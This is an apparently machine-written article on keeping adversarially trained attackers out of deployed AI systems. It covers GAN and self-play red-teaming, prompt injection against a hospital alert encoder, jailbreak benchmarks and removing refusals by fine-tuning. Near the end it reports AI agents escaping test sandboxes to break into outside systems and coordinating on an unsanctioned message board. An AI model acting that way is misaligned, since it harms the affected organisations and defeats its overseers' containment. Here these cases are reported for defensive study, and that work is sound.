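# Keeping training-time adversaries out of deployed AI systems: removed attackers, frozen policies and confined language models

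## The three separations and what each is meant to prevent

Adversarial training is a machine learning method in which one model learns a task while a second learns to make the first fail. It spread with image generators in the 2010s, and researchers now use it in robotics, network security and language model training. After training, the builders usually keep only the model that does the useful work.

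When builders put the useful model into a product, they may assure a customer or regulator that the attacker is absent, that the policy (the learned rule that chooses actions) no longer learns, and that any language model in the system only encodes inputs and explains decisions. Each of these is a separation claim, a statement that a named component is absent from the deployed system, unchanging, or unable to affect its decisions. How much assurance such a claim gives depends on what the training produced.

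### Two players with opposed rewards

The best-known early version comes from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. They set two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator looks at an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real training data and not from the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Both networks play for a single quantity, V:

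$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is an average over real images x, and is high when the discriminator D gives them a probability near 1. The second is an average over generated images G(z), where z is the random input, and is high when D gives them a probability near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator's parameters (its adjustable numbers, or weights) to raise V and the generator's parameters to lower it. If the generator matches the real data perfectly, the discriminator can do no better than output ½ for every image. V is then log ½ + log ½, or about −1.39, and Goodfellow and colleagues proved that no generator can push V lower against the best possible discriminator.

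In practice they alternated k small updates to the discriminator with one to the generator, using k = 1 in their experiments. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on these networks describes training as a game rather than ordinary optimisation because each player's loss depends on parameters that only the other player controls.

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, carried the idea over to agents that act. In reinforcement learning an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy towards actions that earn more. Their protagonist was a simulated robot learning to walk, swim or balance. Their adversary was a second learned agent that pushed on the robot's feet or body. Whenever the protagonist received a reward r, the adversary received −r, so one could gain only what the other lost. The protagonist's problem is then

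$$\max_{\mu} \min_{\nu} R(\mu,\nu)$$

where μ is the protagonist's policy, ν the adversary's, and R the total reward the protagonist can expect. The formula reads from the inside out: for each candidate policy, find the adversary that hurts it most, then pick the candidate whose worst case is least bad.

In an invented example, a network defender has two candidate policies and an attacker has two plans. Policy A scores 95 against the first plan and 40 against the second, while policy B scores 70 and 60. A has the better average (67.5 against 65), but under the min-max rule the defender chooses B, because its lowest score is 60 and A's is 40. The defender gives up some performance against the easier plan to do better against the harder one.

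Pinto and colleagues also alternated training, holding the adversary fixed while the protagonist learned, then swapping the roles and repeating. They advised against fixing the adversary permanently, since the protagonist could simply learn that one opponent's behavior. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), which jointly trains attacker and defender policies for language-model agents, still tests this choice by including a baseline whose attacker stops learning early.

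If the adversary has too much force, it can always win, and the protagonist then learns nothing. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary in this scheme can also converge faster than the protagonist, which produces overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training; later remedies add stability conditions from control theory, which require more tuning, or restrict where the adversary may act. A successful run therefore keeps a capable attacker competitive with an improving defender for a long time, so the builders end up with a good attacker whether or not they have a use for one.

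### Dropping the adversary after training

For most of this history, nobody needed a reason to drop the adversary, because the generator makes an image in one pass without the discriminator. Valvano, Leo and Tsaftaris (2021), in *Stop Throwing Away Discriminators! Re-using Adversaries for Test-Time Training*, described discarding the discriminator as normal practice and argued against it. They worked on heart scans, where one network outlines the organ and a discriminator learns which outlines look plausible. At test time they kept the discriminator and used its score to adjust a small add-on network for each scan, in 50 steps that took about ten seconds per patient. On one dataset, this modestly raised the average overlap with the correct outline, from 71.2 to 72.4 out of 100.

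Two earlier papers also used the discriminator after training. *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (2018) used it to filter out poor samples, and *Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) used its gradients to refine them. The decision to keep or discard the discriminator depended on sample quality and computing time, since a leftover discriminator posed no danger.

Pinto and colleagues tested the protagonist without the adversary because a real robot would have no such opponent, and they wanted to know whether the training had helped anyway. They also did not claim that the adversary's absence guaranteed anything. Their best policy clearly beat the best ordinary one on two of five tasks (5,444 against 5,093 for a running robot, and 5,854 against 5,418 for a walking one) and roughly matched it on the other three.

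The reason for removal has since changed. OpenAI states in *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post about a model trained to attack other language models, that it keeps the attacker separate from deployed models so that its malicious capabilities stay out of the wrong hands. The engineering step looks the same as in 2014, but it now carries a security claim, which needs evidence. A team that deletes a discriminator to save memory has no reason to check whether a copy survived.

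### A hospital network as the running example

The example used from here on, including its numbers, is invented. A hospital has a network of 600 workstations, servers and medical-device controllers, defended by a learned policy. At each step the policy can wait, or it can inspect, isolate or reconnect any one machine, which makes 1 + 3 × 600 = 1,801 possible actions. Isolating a machine cuts it off from the network, which stops an intruder but may also stop a nurse from seeing a drug chart. The vendor trained the policy against a learned attacker that starts on one compromised workstation and tries to reach the patient-records server. A language model serves both as an encoder, which turns the text of security alerts into fixed fields that the policy can read, and as an explainer, which describes each decision to the hospital's security analysts.

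Training takes place entirely inside a simulated copy of the network. The attacker sees the machines it already controls and picks its next move. The simulator carries out the move and produces alerts, some in free text. The encoder turns that text into fields for the machine, the type of event and its severity. The policy takes these fields and ordinary network measurements as input and picks an action, which the simulator also carries out. The simulator then calculates how much of the hospital is compromised and how much is offline, and gives the policy a reward r and the attacker −r. The training code updates one of them while keeping the other fixed. The explainer can be left out.

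The deployed loop has no simulator, reward, updates or trained attacker, though a human may well be attacking the network. Alerts from the real network pass through the encoder to the policy, which chooses an action and sends it to the software that controls network access. A copy of the policy's inputs and action then goes to the explainer, which sends its text to an analyst's screen. The explainer has no connection back to the policy or to the network controls.

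The simulator's record of exactly which machines the attacker holds must also stay in training, because no real hospital has that information. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026), a system that learns defence policies for operational networks, uses labels of the attacker's actions and targets to train a prediction component but never feeds them to the policy. *SoK* (2026), a review of pitfalls in reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, lists perfect knowledge of the network and continued access to the true state among the assumptions that make published defenders unusable in practice.

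Real designs come close to the hospital system. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) uses a graph network, not a language model, to compress the recent login activity around a suspicious machine into 64 numbers. A learned policy uses those numbers to pick one of five investigative actions, and a language model writes the account that analysts read. A person must approve any change to the infrastructure.

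### What each claim prevents and what it leaves open

The first claim is that the attacker is absent, which is meant to prevent its theft or misuse. An intruder who copied the hospital's installation and found the attacker in it would have a tool that had been trained, perhaps for millions of steps, against this very defender. A configuration mistake could also cause damage by running a self-test on the live network. Some of the attacker's skill might not transfer, since builders can give a simulated adversary powers that nobody has in reality (Pinto and colleagues mention changing a robot's mass or the friction of the floor), but a prudent vendor would not count on that.

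The attacker's absence does not make the defender good at resisting attacks. That has to be measured, usually by the attack success rate, which is defined in two ways. Suppose the vendor tests the defender in 50 scenarios with 20 attack attempts in each, and 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread over 12 scenarios. The rate is 3% per attempt and 24% per scenario. Neither figure can be calculated from the other, because successes may cluster in a few scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, about 46% of scenarios would be expected to contain at least one success. Both definitions have been used for OpenAI's attacker. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on that attacker, defines the rate in one experiment as the share of test cases in which at least one attack works, while OpenAI averages over all attempts in a comparison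 of successive models. A hospital whose intruders can try again should ask for the per-scenario rate and the number of attempts behind it. The absence of the attacker's files also doesn't show whether the defender's own weights learned to attack, which can happen when one model plays both sides.

The second claim, that the policy is frozen, means that its learned parameters do not change in use. This guards against a policy that passes its tests and later learns to behave differently. It also prevents an intruder from training the policy, for instance by staging harmless alerts until it learns to ignore them. *Position* (2026) favours learning after deployment, but it also gives the case for a fixed policy, which is that testers can examine it exhaustively, catalogue its failures and establish its limits beforehand. "Exhaustively" is too strong for a policy with 1,801 actions and an enormous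 range of inputs. The sounder argument is that even incomplete test results still describe the policy that is running.

*Position* also objects that fixed policies either degrade or need people to intervene, and that both carry risks. This seems right. For example, when a hospital replaces its login system, the policy's inputs change even though its parameters stay the same. But the paper's conclusion that fixed policies are therefore no safer does not follow for every system. Where someone can retest and replace the policy on a schedule, human intervention may be the smaller risk. However, a fixed policy also gives a patient attacker more time to find weaknesses before it changes.

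Frozen weights do not guarantee frozen behaviour either. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes an agent whose weights never change but whose actions depend on an external memory that grows as tasks arrive, so last month's tests may no longer apply.

The third claim confines the language model to encoding and explaining. Experience with models that choose actions shows why a builder would want this. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025), a model defending a simulated network gave hallucinated reasons for some of its choices, mistook which fellow agent had sent a message, and in some cases changed the definition of an action. It communicated usefully with other agents without task-specific training, but incurred more penalties than the trained policy. Vallabhaneni and colleagues add that isolating a host directly disrupts the business, and that such an action needs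 consistency and auditability, which free text generation does not offer.

The weak point of confinement is that the encoder's output still feeds into every decision. A prompt injection is text from an outside source that a language model wrongly treats as an instruction. Wallace and colleagues distinguish direct injections, which a user types in, from indirect ones, which sit in material the model reads, such as a web page or the output of a tool. The hospital mainly faces indirect injections. An intruder who can choose a file name can get a sentence into an alert, and if that sentence leads the encoder to write "severity: low", the policy may leave the machine connected. The language model would then have affected the decision without choosing an action. The explainer can also affect decisions, though less directly, because an analyst who reads a fluent but false explanation may reverse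 a correct isolation. SENTINEL-RL has the same weakness, since a person approves changes after reading the model's account. It also has another, because a second language model checks the evidence for each proposed action.

### Why one claim says nothing about the others

The three claims are independent, as three versions of the hospital system show. In the first, the vendor deletes the attacker but lets the policy learn every night from analysts' corrections and gives the language model a command for isolating machines in an emergency, so only the first claim holds. In the second, the vendor permanently fixes the policy's parameters but ships the attacker for weekly self-tests and leaves the language model its emergency command, so only the second claim holds. In the third, the vendor restricts the language model to its two jobs but ships the attacker and lets the policy keep training against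 it, so only the third claim holds.

Published systems are mixed in the same way. *Ask the Expert* (Martinez, Satyam and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to advise on hard cases during training, and the advice can add at most 0.01 to the reward at any step. It then discards the language model, citing the model's delay and the trust problems of running it live. Discarding the model satisfies the third claim more thoroughly than confining it would, but has no bearing on the first, because the attackers are scripted programs and there was no learned attacker to remove. SENTINEL-RL does not let its language model choose actions, but it uses analysts' feedback to refine its collection of policies, so a buyer could not infer from the restriction on the language model that the policy will stay as tested.

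In practice, the claims affect one another. A vendor who wants the defender to keep improving against a learned attacker must keep that attacker somewhere, and the easiest place is next to the defender. Giving up the second claim therefore makes the first harder to maintain, unless the vendor retrains elsewhere and ships only the new policy.

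## Should attacker and defender share weights?

Before training begins, the vendor decides whether the attacker and the defender will share one set of parameters or have separate sets. With separate sets, the vendor can remove the attacker later by leaving its files out of the product, but a shared set produces both the attacks and the defence, so the vendor cannot delete the attacker without deleting the defender.

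Sharing only part of the network causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the hospital vendor saves memory by training one network with a common body of 3 million parameters and two output layers, one that scores the defender's 1,801 actions and one that scores 1,200 attack moves. If the body passes 256 numbers to each layer, the attack layer has 308,400 parameters (256 × 1,200 weights plus 1,200 offsets), or about 8% of the network. The vendor can delete that layer but still ships the body, which was trained to find routes to the patient-records server as well as to block them. A thief would have to train a new output layer, which is probably much less work than training an attacker from scratch.

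### Separate weights: GPT-Red

Wallace and colleagues started GPT-Red, OpenAI's attack model, from GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time. They trained it with roughly as much computing as OpenAI spends on the reinforcement learning of a production model. Each round of training had five steps:

1. The training code picks a task such as a web search, a defender, a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, and a goal such as leaking a password.
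2. The attacker writes an attack and tries it on the defender through a tool that returns the defender's response. It revises the attack until it is satisfied or runs out of time, then submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something an outsider could not reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
4. The code inserts the final attack into the defender's task and lets the defender carry on.
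5. The attacker earns a reward if the attack reached its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and for finishing its original task. The code then updates both.

The two rewards are usually not exact opposites, since a defender can resist an attack and still fail at its task.

In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender did well against that defender and worse against others. Wallace and colleagues therefore used a varied population of defenders, which forced the attacker to look for each model's particular weakness. This makes the attacker more useful to its builders, but also more dangerous if they lose control of it. GPT-Red's attacks worked on models and tasks that it had not trained on, including a live agent that runs a vending machine.

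OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers in a copy of a public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. Part of the gap comes from GPT-Red's tool for querying the target. In the technical paper, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI never trained as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it had to write its attack without querying the target, and did clearly better when it could. Keeping GPT-Red out of a product therefore does not remove all of the product's attacking ability.

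### How OpenAI tested the defender

GPT-Red then generated attacks for the training of GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of that generation, fails on 0.05% (one in 2,000) of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, averaged over all attempts in held-out environments. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 2,000 of them would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The 0.05% figure also measures resistance to the same attacker that generated attacks for the model's training.

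The tests on indirect injections were harder. Wallace and colleagues measured how often GPT-Red's attacks succeeded over repeated trials, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each kind of task, and all tasks in agentic coding, where a model uses many tools to work on software. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these tests, though errors in labels and scoring may explain some of the failures.

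In a rerun of the competition with GPT-Red as the attacker, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack in the competition's set, counting one result that was misgraded and then corrected by a person. The human-written attacks are valuable evidence because most of the other tests use attacks written by GPT-Red, so those tests are better at showing resistance to new tasks than to new attackers.

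### The attacks still reach the defender

OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 separate but trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, which is the purpose of the method. During this training, GPT-5.6 read attacks as part of its input, and the reward favoured responses that ignored them. It was not rewarded for writing attacks, but learning to recognise them may make a model better at describing or imitating them. Separate weights therefore do not guarantee that the defender learns nothing about attacking. The published results measure how well GPT-5.6 resists attacks, not how well it writes them.

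The two OpenAI documents also disagree about when training on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors began. The paper dates it to GPT-5.2 and the post to GPT-5.3, so a customer cannot tell from these documents whether GPT-5.2 was trained on such attacks.

The vendor can therefore truthfully tell the hospital that the attacker's weights are absent, but not that the defender never saw the attacker's output, because any useful adversarial training exposes the defender to that output.

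### Two smaller models taking turns

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) also used separate weights, with models small enough for other groups to train. They first trained the attacker against a fixed defender, then alternated between training the two, as Pinto and colleagues had, switching every ten steps. The defender's batches mixed harmful and harmless requests, so it could not win by refusing everything.

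Their algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, scores several attempts at the same goal and compares each with the group. An attempt's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

$$\hat{A} = \frac{r - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

where r is the attempt's score. Suppose four attacks score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation about 0.29, so the last attack has an advantage of about +1.7 and the others fall between −0.3 and −0.7. Training makes attacks like the last one more likely. If all four score zero, no attack stands out and the model learns nothing from the group.

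The attacker needs a head start because, when both models began untrained, the defender dominated. Deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Average attack success on WildJailbreak, a benchmark of disguised harmful requests, was 32.1% without the head start and 21.8% with it. Results varied widely between the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

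Separate weights also let the attacker be larger than the defender, which is impossible when both are the same model. A defender with 7 billion parameters had a 31.7% attack success rate on WildJailbreak after training against an attacker of its own size, and 21.2% after training against one with 14 billion. However, training against the larger attacker also reduced the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the defender answered, from 95.6% to 88.8%.

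The usual objection to separate weights is that they take more memory, but adapters reduce the amount needed. An adapter is a small set of added parameters that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their models this way. For a 4,096 × 4,096 block of weights, an adapter of rank 16 (a measure of its size) has 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 parameters, or 0.8% of the block. A vendor could train one adapter for the attacker and another for the defender on the same base model, then leave the attacker's small file out of the deployed system, provided that nobody has merged it into the base.

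### One model in both roles

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a method called Self-RedTeam to train a single language model to both attack and defend. Jaques, a co-author, explains in the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* (2025) that the same model plays both sides under different system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), and the prompt alone tells it which side it is on.

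A training step starts with a batch of short requests, half harmful and half harmless. The model first follows the attacker's instructions and rewrites half of each kind, disguising the harmful requests and making the harmless ones look suspicious. The same model then answers the whole batch under the defender's instructions. A separate classifier judges whether each request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.

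The defender gains points for a harmless answer, and further points for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one. It loses the same number of points for each part it gets wrong, and the attacker's game score is the negative of the defender's. If each part is worth one point, a harmful answer to a harmful request gives the defender −2 and the attacker +2. Both sides also earn points for following the required format, and the attacker earns points for preserving the original request's intent.

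The training code compares each score with the average for the same role, then combines the results into one update to the shared weights. Liu and colleagues found that using separate averages was critical. If the defender wins nine games in ten, another defender win is much less informative than an attacker win, and separate averages preserve that difference.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) has a similar design and trains one set of parameters as both attacker and defender. A judge model scores each answer from 1 to 5, the code turns the score into complementary rewards for the two roles, and an adjustable constant sets how much each role counts.

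### What the safety theorem covers

Self-RedTeam comes with a theorem about Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing its own policy alone. Let r be the reward for a prompt and its answer, equal to −1 if the answer is unsafe and at least 0 if it is safe. The theorem states that at equilibrium the defender's policy, π*, satisfies

$$r(y, \pi^*(y)) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } y$$

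Suppose some prompt still drew an unsafe answer at equilibrium. An attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1, the worst possible score, so the equilibrium attacker must do at least as well. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by changing its policy, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

The guarantee depends on several conditions. Training has to reach an exact equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is hard. Jaques also says in her talk that the guarantee is conditional on reaching equilibrium. "Safe" means safe according to the reward model, so any error in that model carries over to the guarantee. The attacker must be free to send any prompt, and blanket refusal must score at least 0.

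Liu and colleagues describe the version closest to the real training as a game with constraints, one of which forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests, and state that the theorem applies unchanged. But the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which this constraint rules out. The argument would need a different fallback, such as a defender that refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one safely. The assumption that such a defender is available is much stronger than the assumption that a model can refuse.

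The theorem also gives no reason to share weights. It assumes the two policies can change independently, which is closer to true of separate models. Even a perfect equilibrium would only mean that the attacker cannot beat this defender, and the same attacks might work very well on other models.

### Whether sharing produces a better defender

Liu and colleagues tested their method on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an openly available model, by training versions with different parts left out. The main comparison is between a defender trained through self-play and one trained on a fixed set of attacks. Both also learned from examples of ordinary helpful answers. On WildJailbreak, attack success was 74.2% for the original model, 50.5% for the defender trained on fixed attacks, and 37.2% after self-play. On DAN, a benchmark of prompts that tell a model to ignore its rules, attack success was essentially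 the same for the two defenders (10.4% and 10.6%).

This is decent evidence that attacks are better when they adapt during training. It doesn't show that one model is better than two, because no version in the comparison had a separate attacker that also adapted. Self-play also produced 50% more training examples, so some of its advantage may come from the extra data. Liu and colleagues give mainly practical reasons for using one model. A second would double the memory or complicate the training, and they also wanted to see how far a model could improve by finding its own weaknesses. Their runs took about two to four hours on four high-end processors.

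Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue for using separate models for the attacker and defender. They think sharing parameters can entangle the two goals and weaken the attacks, and the attacker may even start refusing to attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare the three methods, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the defender in each. The figures are attack success rates in percent, so lower is better.

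| Training | Weights | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 |
| Liu and colleagues | Shared | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 22.0 |
| Paulus and colleagues | Separate | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, 7B attacker | Separate | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 |

The separate-weight methods do better in every column, but the methods also differ in their learning algorithms and rewards. Bullwinkel and colleagues copied the figures for the other two methods from Paulus and colleagues, who were promoting their own method. In Liu and colleagues' evaluation of the same base model, self-play cut attack success on DAN from 39.0% to 22.2%, which would be better than the 25.7% in the last row. The table therefore supports little more than doubt that sharing weights helps.

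There is also little direct evidence that the roles interfere with each other. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) compares the parameter changes that each role calls for, using a measure that is −1 when they are exactly opposed and 0 when unrelated. It concludes that the roles conflict in a shared model and that separate adapters prevent this. But one of the values it gives for the conflict is −0.005, which is about one standard error from zero and could easily be due to chance.

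The attackers' refusals are more informative. Liu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, when playing attacker, refused to write 25.3% of its attacks (1,144 of 4,527), while three Qwen models refused at most 0.11%. They attribute this to Llama's general tendency to refuse too much. They also trained a version of Llama that had already been modified to remove its refusals. Before training, it gave safe responses to only 1.4% of the toxic requests in one benchmark, yet its attacker refused 7.2% of the time. This version probably learned to refuse as a defender and then carried the habit into its attacks. If behaviour can spread from defender to attacker, a vendor should not assume that it can't spread the other way.

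### An attack mode in the finished model

In an appendix on safeguards, Liu and colleagues warn that their trained models, and the attacker role in particular, need extra protection against misuse. They propose a system prompt that tells the model to refuse requests resembling the attacker's instructions, a classifier that monitors inputs and outputs, and a download agreement in which users promise not to misuse the model. They acknowledge that the system prompt cannot stop sophisticated attempts at misuse.

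None of these measures changes the weights. They may work reasonably well when the model runs on the builder's servers and outsiders can only send it text. But the hospital's model runs on the hospital's machines, so an intruder who copies the files can run the model without the system prompt or classifier and ignore the agreement.

The vendor might have this problem even if it never trained a shared-weight policy. The language model that encodes alerts has to resist prompt injections, and self-play is an obvious way to train it to do so. A vendor that buys a model trained this way could delete its own network attacker, truthfully report the deletion, and still ship a model that was trained to write attacks. The claim that the attacker is absent needs to cover every trained component, including those the vendor bought.

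### An opponent that stays in the product

Some systems keep an opponent running on purpose. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes a network defence system with two learned policies, Blue-Team and Red-Team. The system first learns which security events cause which others, and uses this to limit the actions available at each stage of an investigation. The Blue-Team policy looks for threats and proposes a response. The Red-Team policy, which training has made cautious, challenges it. The system measures how far the two disagree and uses the result in a score that determines whether to act or to call a person.

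In security work, a red team normally plays the attacker. This policy instead argues against acting too quickly, so it is a critic and not a training-time adversary in the sense used here.

There is a good case for keeping the critic after training. If the hospital's defender is about to isolate a medication server on weak evidence, the critic can provide a second opinion. Suppose the defender's policy gives isolation a probability of 0.8 and the critic gives it 0.3. A rule that sends the decision to an analyst when the two differ by more than 0.4 would stop the automatic isolation. A stolen critic would also be less dangerous than a stolen attacker, although an intruder could study it to learn what kind of evidence stops the system from acting automatically.

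Zhang and colleagues report false alarms on 1.8% of harmless cases, against 8.4% for the best of three earlier systems. They compared whole systems, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the critic.

A vendor should therefore define the attacker by what training rewarded it for. A promise of "no red team in the product" would wrongly exclude this critic and miss an attacker with another name.

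### Testing for residual attack skill

When the attacker and defender share weights, the vendor cannot show that the attacker is gone by listing the deployed files. The vendor has to measure residual attack skill, the attacking ability that remains in the deployed weights. The basic method is to make the finished model attack and compare its performance with that of similar models that never trained as attackers.

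The test needs a second stage, in which the vendor briefly fine-tunes each model (trains it further on a narrow task) to attack, because a model that is only asked to attack may refuse. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments, the reasoning model Qwen3.5-9B had almost no success as an attacker at first, partly because it recognised the task as harmful and censored itself. It overcame this after about ten training steps and eventually succeeded on 79.1% of goals.

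Being willing to attack also doesn't make a model good at it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried several models with refusals removed, and most attacked poorly. One such version of Qwen2.5-14B succeeded on 22.5% of goals with a single message, no better than the unmodified model's 23.3%, while the trained attacker reached 79.1%. Such a model is a useful extra control. If the shared-weight model does much better than one that merely doesn't refuse, it has probably learned something about attacking.

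In an invented example, the hospital vendor has hardened its encoder by self-play and wants to know what remains. The test uses four models:

- the base model, before any adversarial training
- a defender-only model, which learned to resist a fixed set of attacks
- the shared-weight model that the vendor wants to ship
- a separate trained attacker, to confirm that the test can detect skill

Each model attacks encoders from other suppliers that are new to all four models. Testing the shared-weight model against itself would be misleading, since it has already learned to resist its own attacks. In each of 200 new scenarios, the attacker has five attempts to get a real intrusion labelled as low severity, and it succeeds if any attempt works. The vendor first tests every model with the original attacker instructions, then repeats the test after 50 steps of fine-tuning on different scenarios.

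| Model | By prompt | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 16 of 200 (8%) | 48 of 200 (24%) |
| Defender-only | 10 of 200 (5%) | 44 of 200 (22%) |
| Shared-weight | 14 of 200 (7%) | 104 of 200 (52%) |
| Separate attacker | 120 of 200 (60%) | 128 of 200 (64%) |

When tested by prompting, the shared-weight model looks harmless. It scores slightly lower than the base model, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −6 to +4 percentage points. After both models are fine-tuned, it scores 28 points higher, with an interval of about 19 to 37. Fine-tuning also improved the base model, so the evidence of residual skill is the 28-point gap between the models, not the 52% alone.

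The defender-only model scores 2 points below the base, with an interval from about −10 to +6. Reading attacks during training has not made it a noticeably better attacker, though 200 scenarios are too few to rule out a small effect. Defenders with separate weights, such as GPT-5.6, should be given the same test because their training data also contains attacks.

The vendor can also report how much training a thief would save by stealing the shared-weight model. If that model needs 48 steps to reach 50% success and the base model needs 400, the thief saves 352 steps, or 88% of the training. Hospitals often find this figure easier to interpret than a success rate, and it depends less on when the vendor stopped fine-tuning.

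A hidden skill may not appear if the vendor fine-tunes too little, but with enough fine-tuning every model becomes a good attacker and the differences vanish. The vendor should therefore set the fine-tuning budget and the pass mark (for example, that the upper end of the interval must be less than 10 points above the base) before seeing any results. It should also repeat the fine-tuning from several random starting points, because Bullwinkel and colleagues' results varied so much from run to run.

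A vendor whose model fails might try to suppress the skill instead of retraining. Training the model to refuse is unlikely to be enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which Russinovich and colleagues stripped the safety training from many models with only one harmful prompt and a little fine-tuning. That result concerns refusals, which prevent a model from using a skill it still has. Unlearning, which tries to erase the skill itself, might last longer, but the vendor would have to show this by putting the altered model through the same fine-tuning. If the altered model still learns to attack much faster than the base model does, some of the skill has survived. Retraining with separate weights or adapters would probably take less work than proving that the skill is gone.

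## Confining the attacker while it trains and tests

An attacker with separate weights is easy to leave out of a product, but during training it runs on the vendor's computers and can do damage there. It might reach a production system over the network, use a password or access key that someone left accessible, or attack a live system that the vendor connected as a target.

The danger depends on what the attacker can output. The hospital vendor's network attacker only picks from its 1,200 simulated moves, so it cannot affect a real machine unless someone connects those moves to real tools. The vendor may also train a language model to attack the encoder. That attacker writes free text and may run code, so it needs much stronger confinement. OpenAI, for example, gave GPT-Red a general terminal as well as the tool for querying its target.

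Security standards already include controls for separating environments. SP 800-53 Revision 5, a catalogue of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes control CM-4(1), which covers testing changes in an environment separate from the operational one. ISO/IEC 27001:2022, an international standard for managing information security, lists the separation of development, test and production environments as control 8.31. These controls mainly protect production from faulty changes and careless testers. A vendor could satisfy an auditor on both and still have a test environment that cannot contain a program that tries to escape.

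### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Two companies discovered in 2026 that their test environments had failed to contain AI agents. The agents were general-purpose models under evaluation or in training, not attackers built for adversarial training.

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated", with network access only for installing software packages through an internal service.

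The main dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, during training. An internal team noticed some of this activity at the time, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not grasp its significance. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and restarted the evaluations, and by 8 July agents had regained internet access. They began breaking into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July.

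OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, 54 days after the first unintended access and eight days after the break-in began. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on an OpenAI conference talk, reports that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

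OpenAI was already monitoring models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also produced an outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, reports in a summary under the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) used an unsanctioned message board. The review covered 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose, so it is better evidence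 about the break-in than about the signs OpenAI missed in May.

OpenAI has since begun restricting outgoing traffic to approved destinations and moving high-risk code into more isolated sandboxes. It also requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

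### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and it published the first results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of 141,006 evaluation runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. An outside company, Irregular, had supplied the test environment. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access. It believed this was true, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

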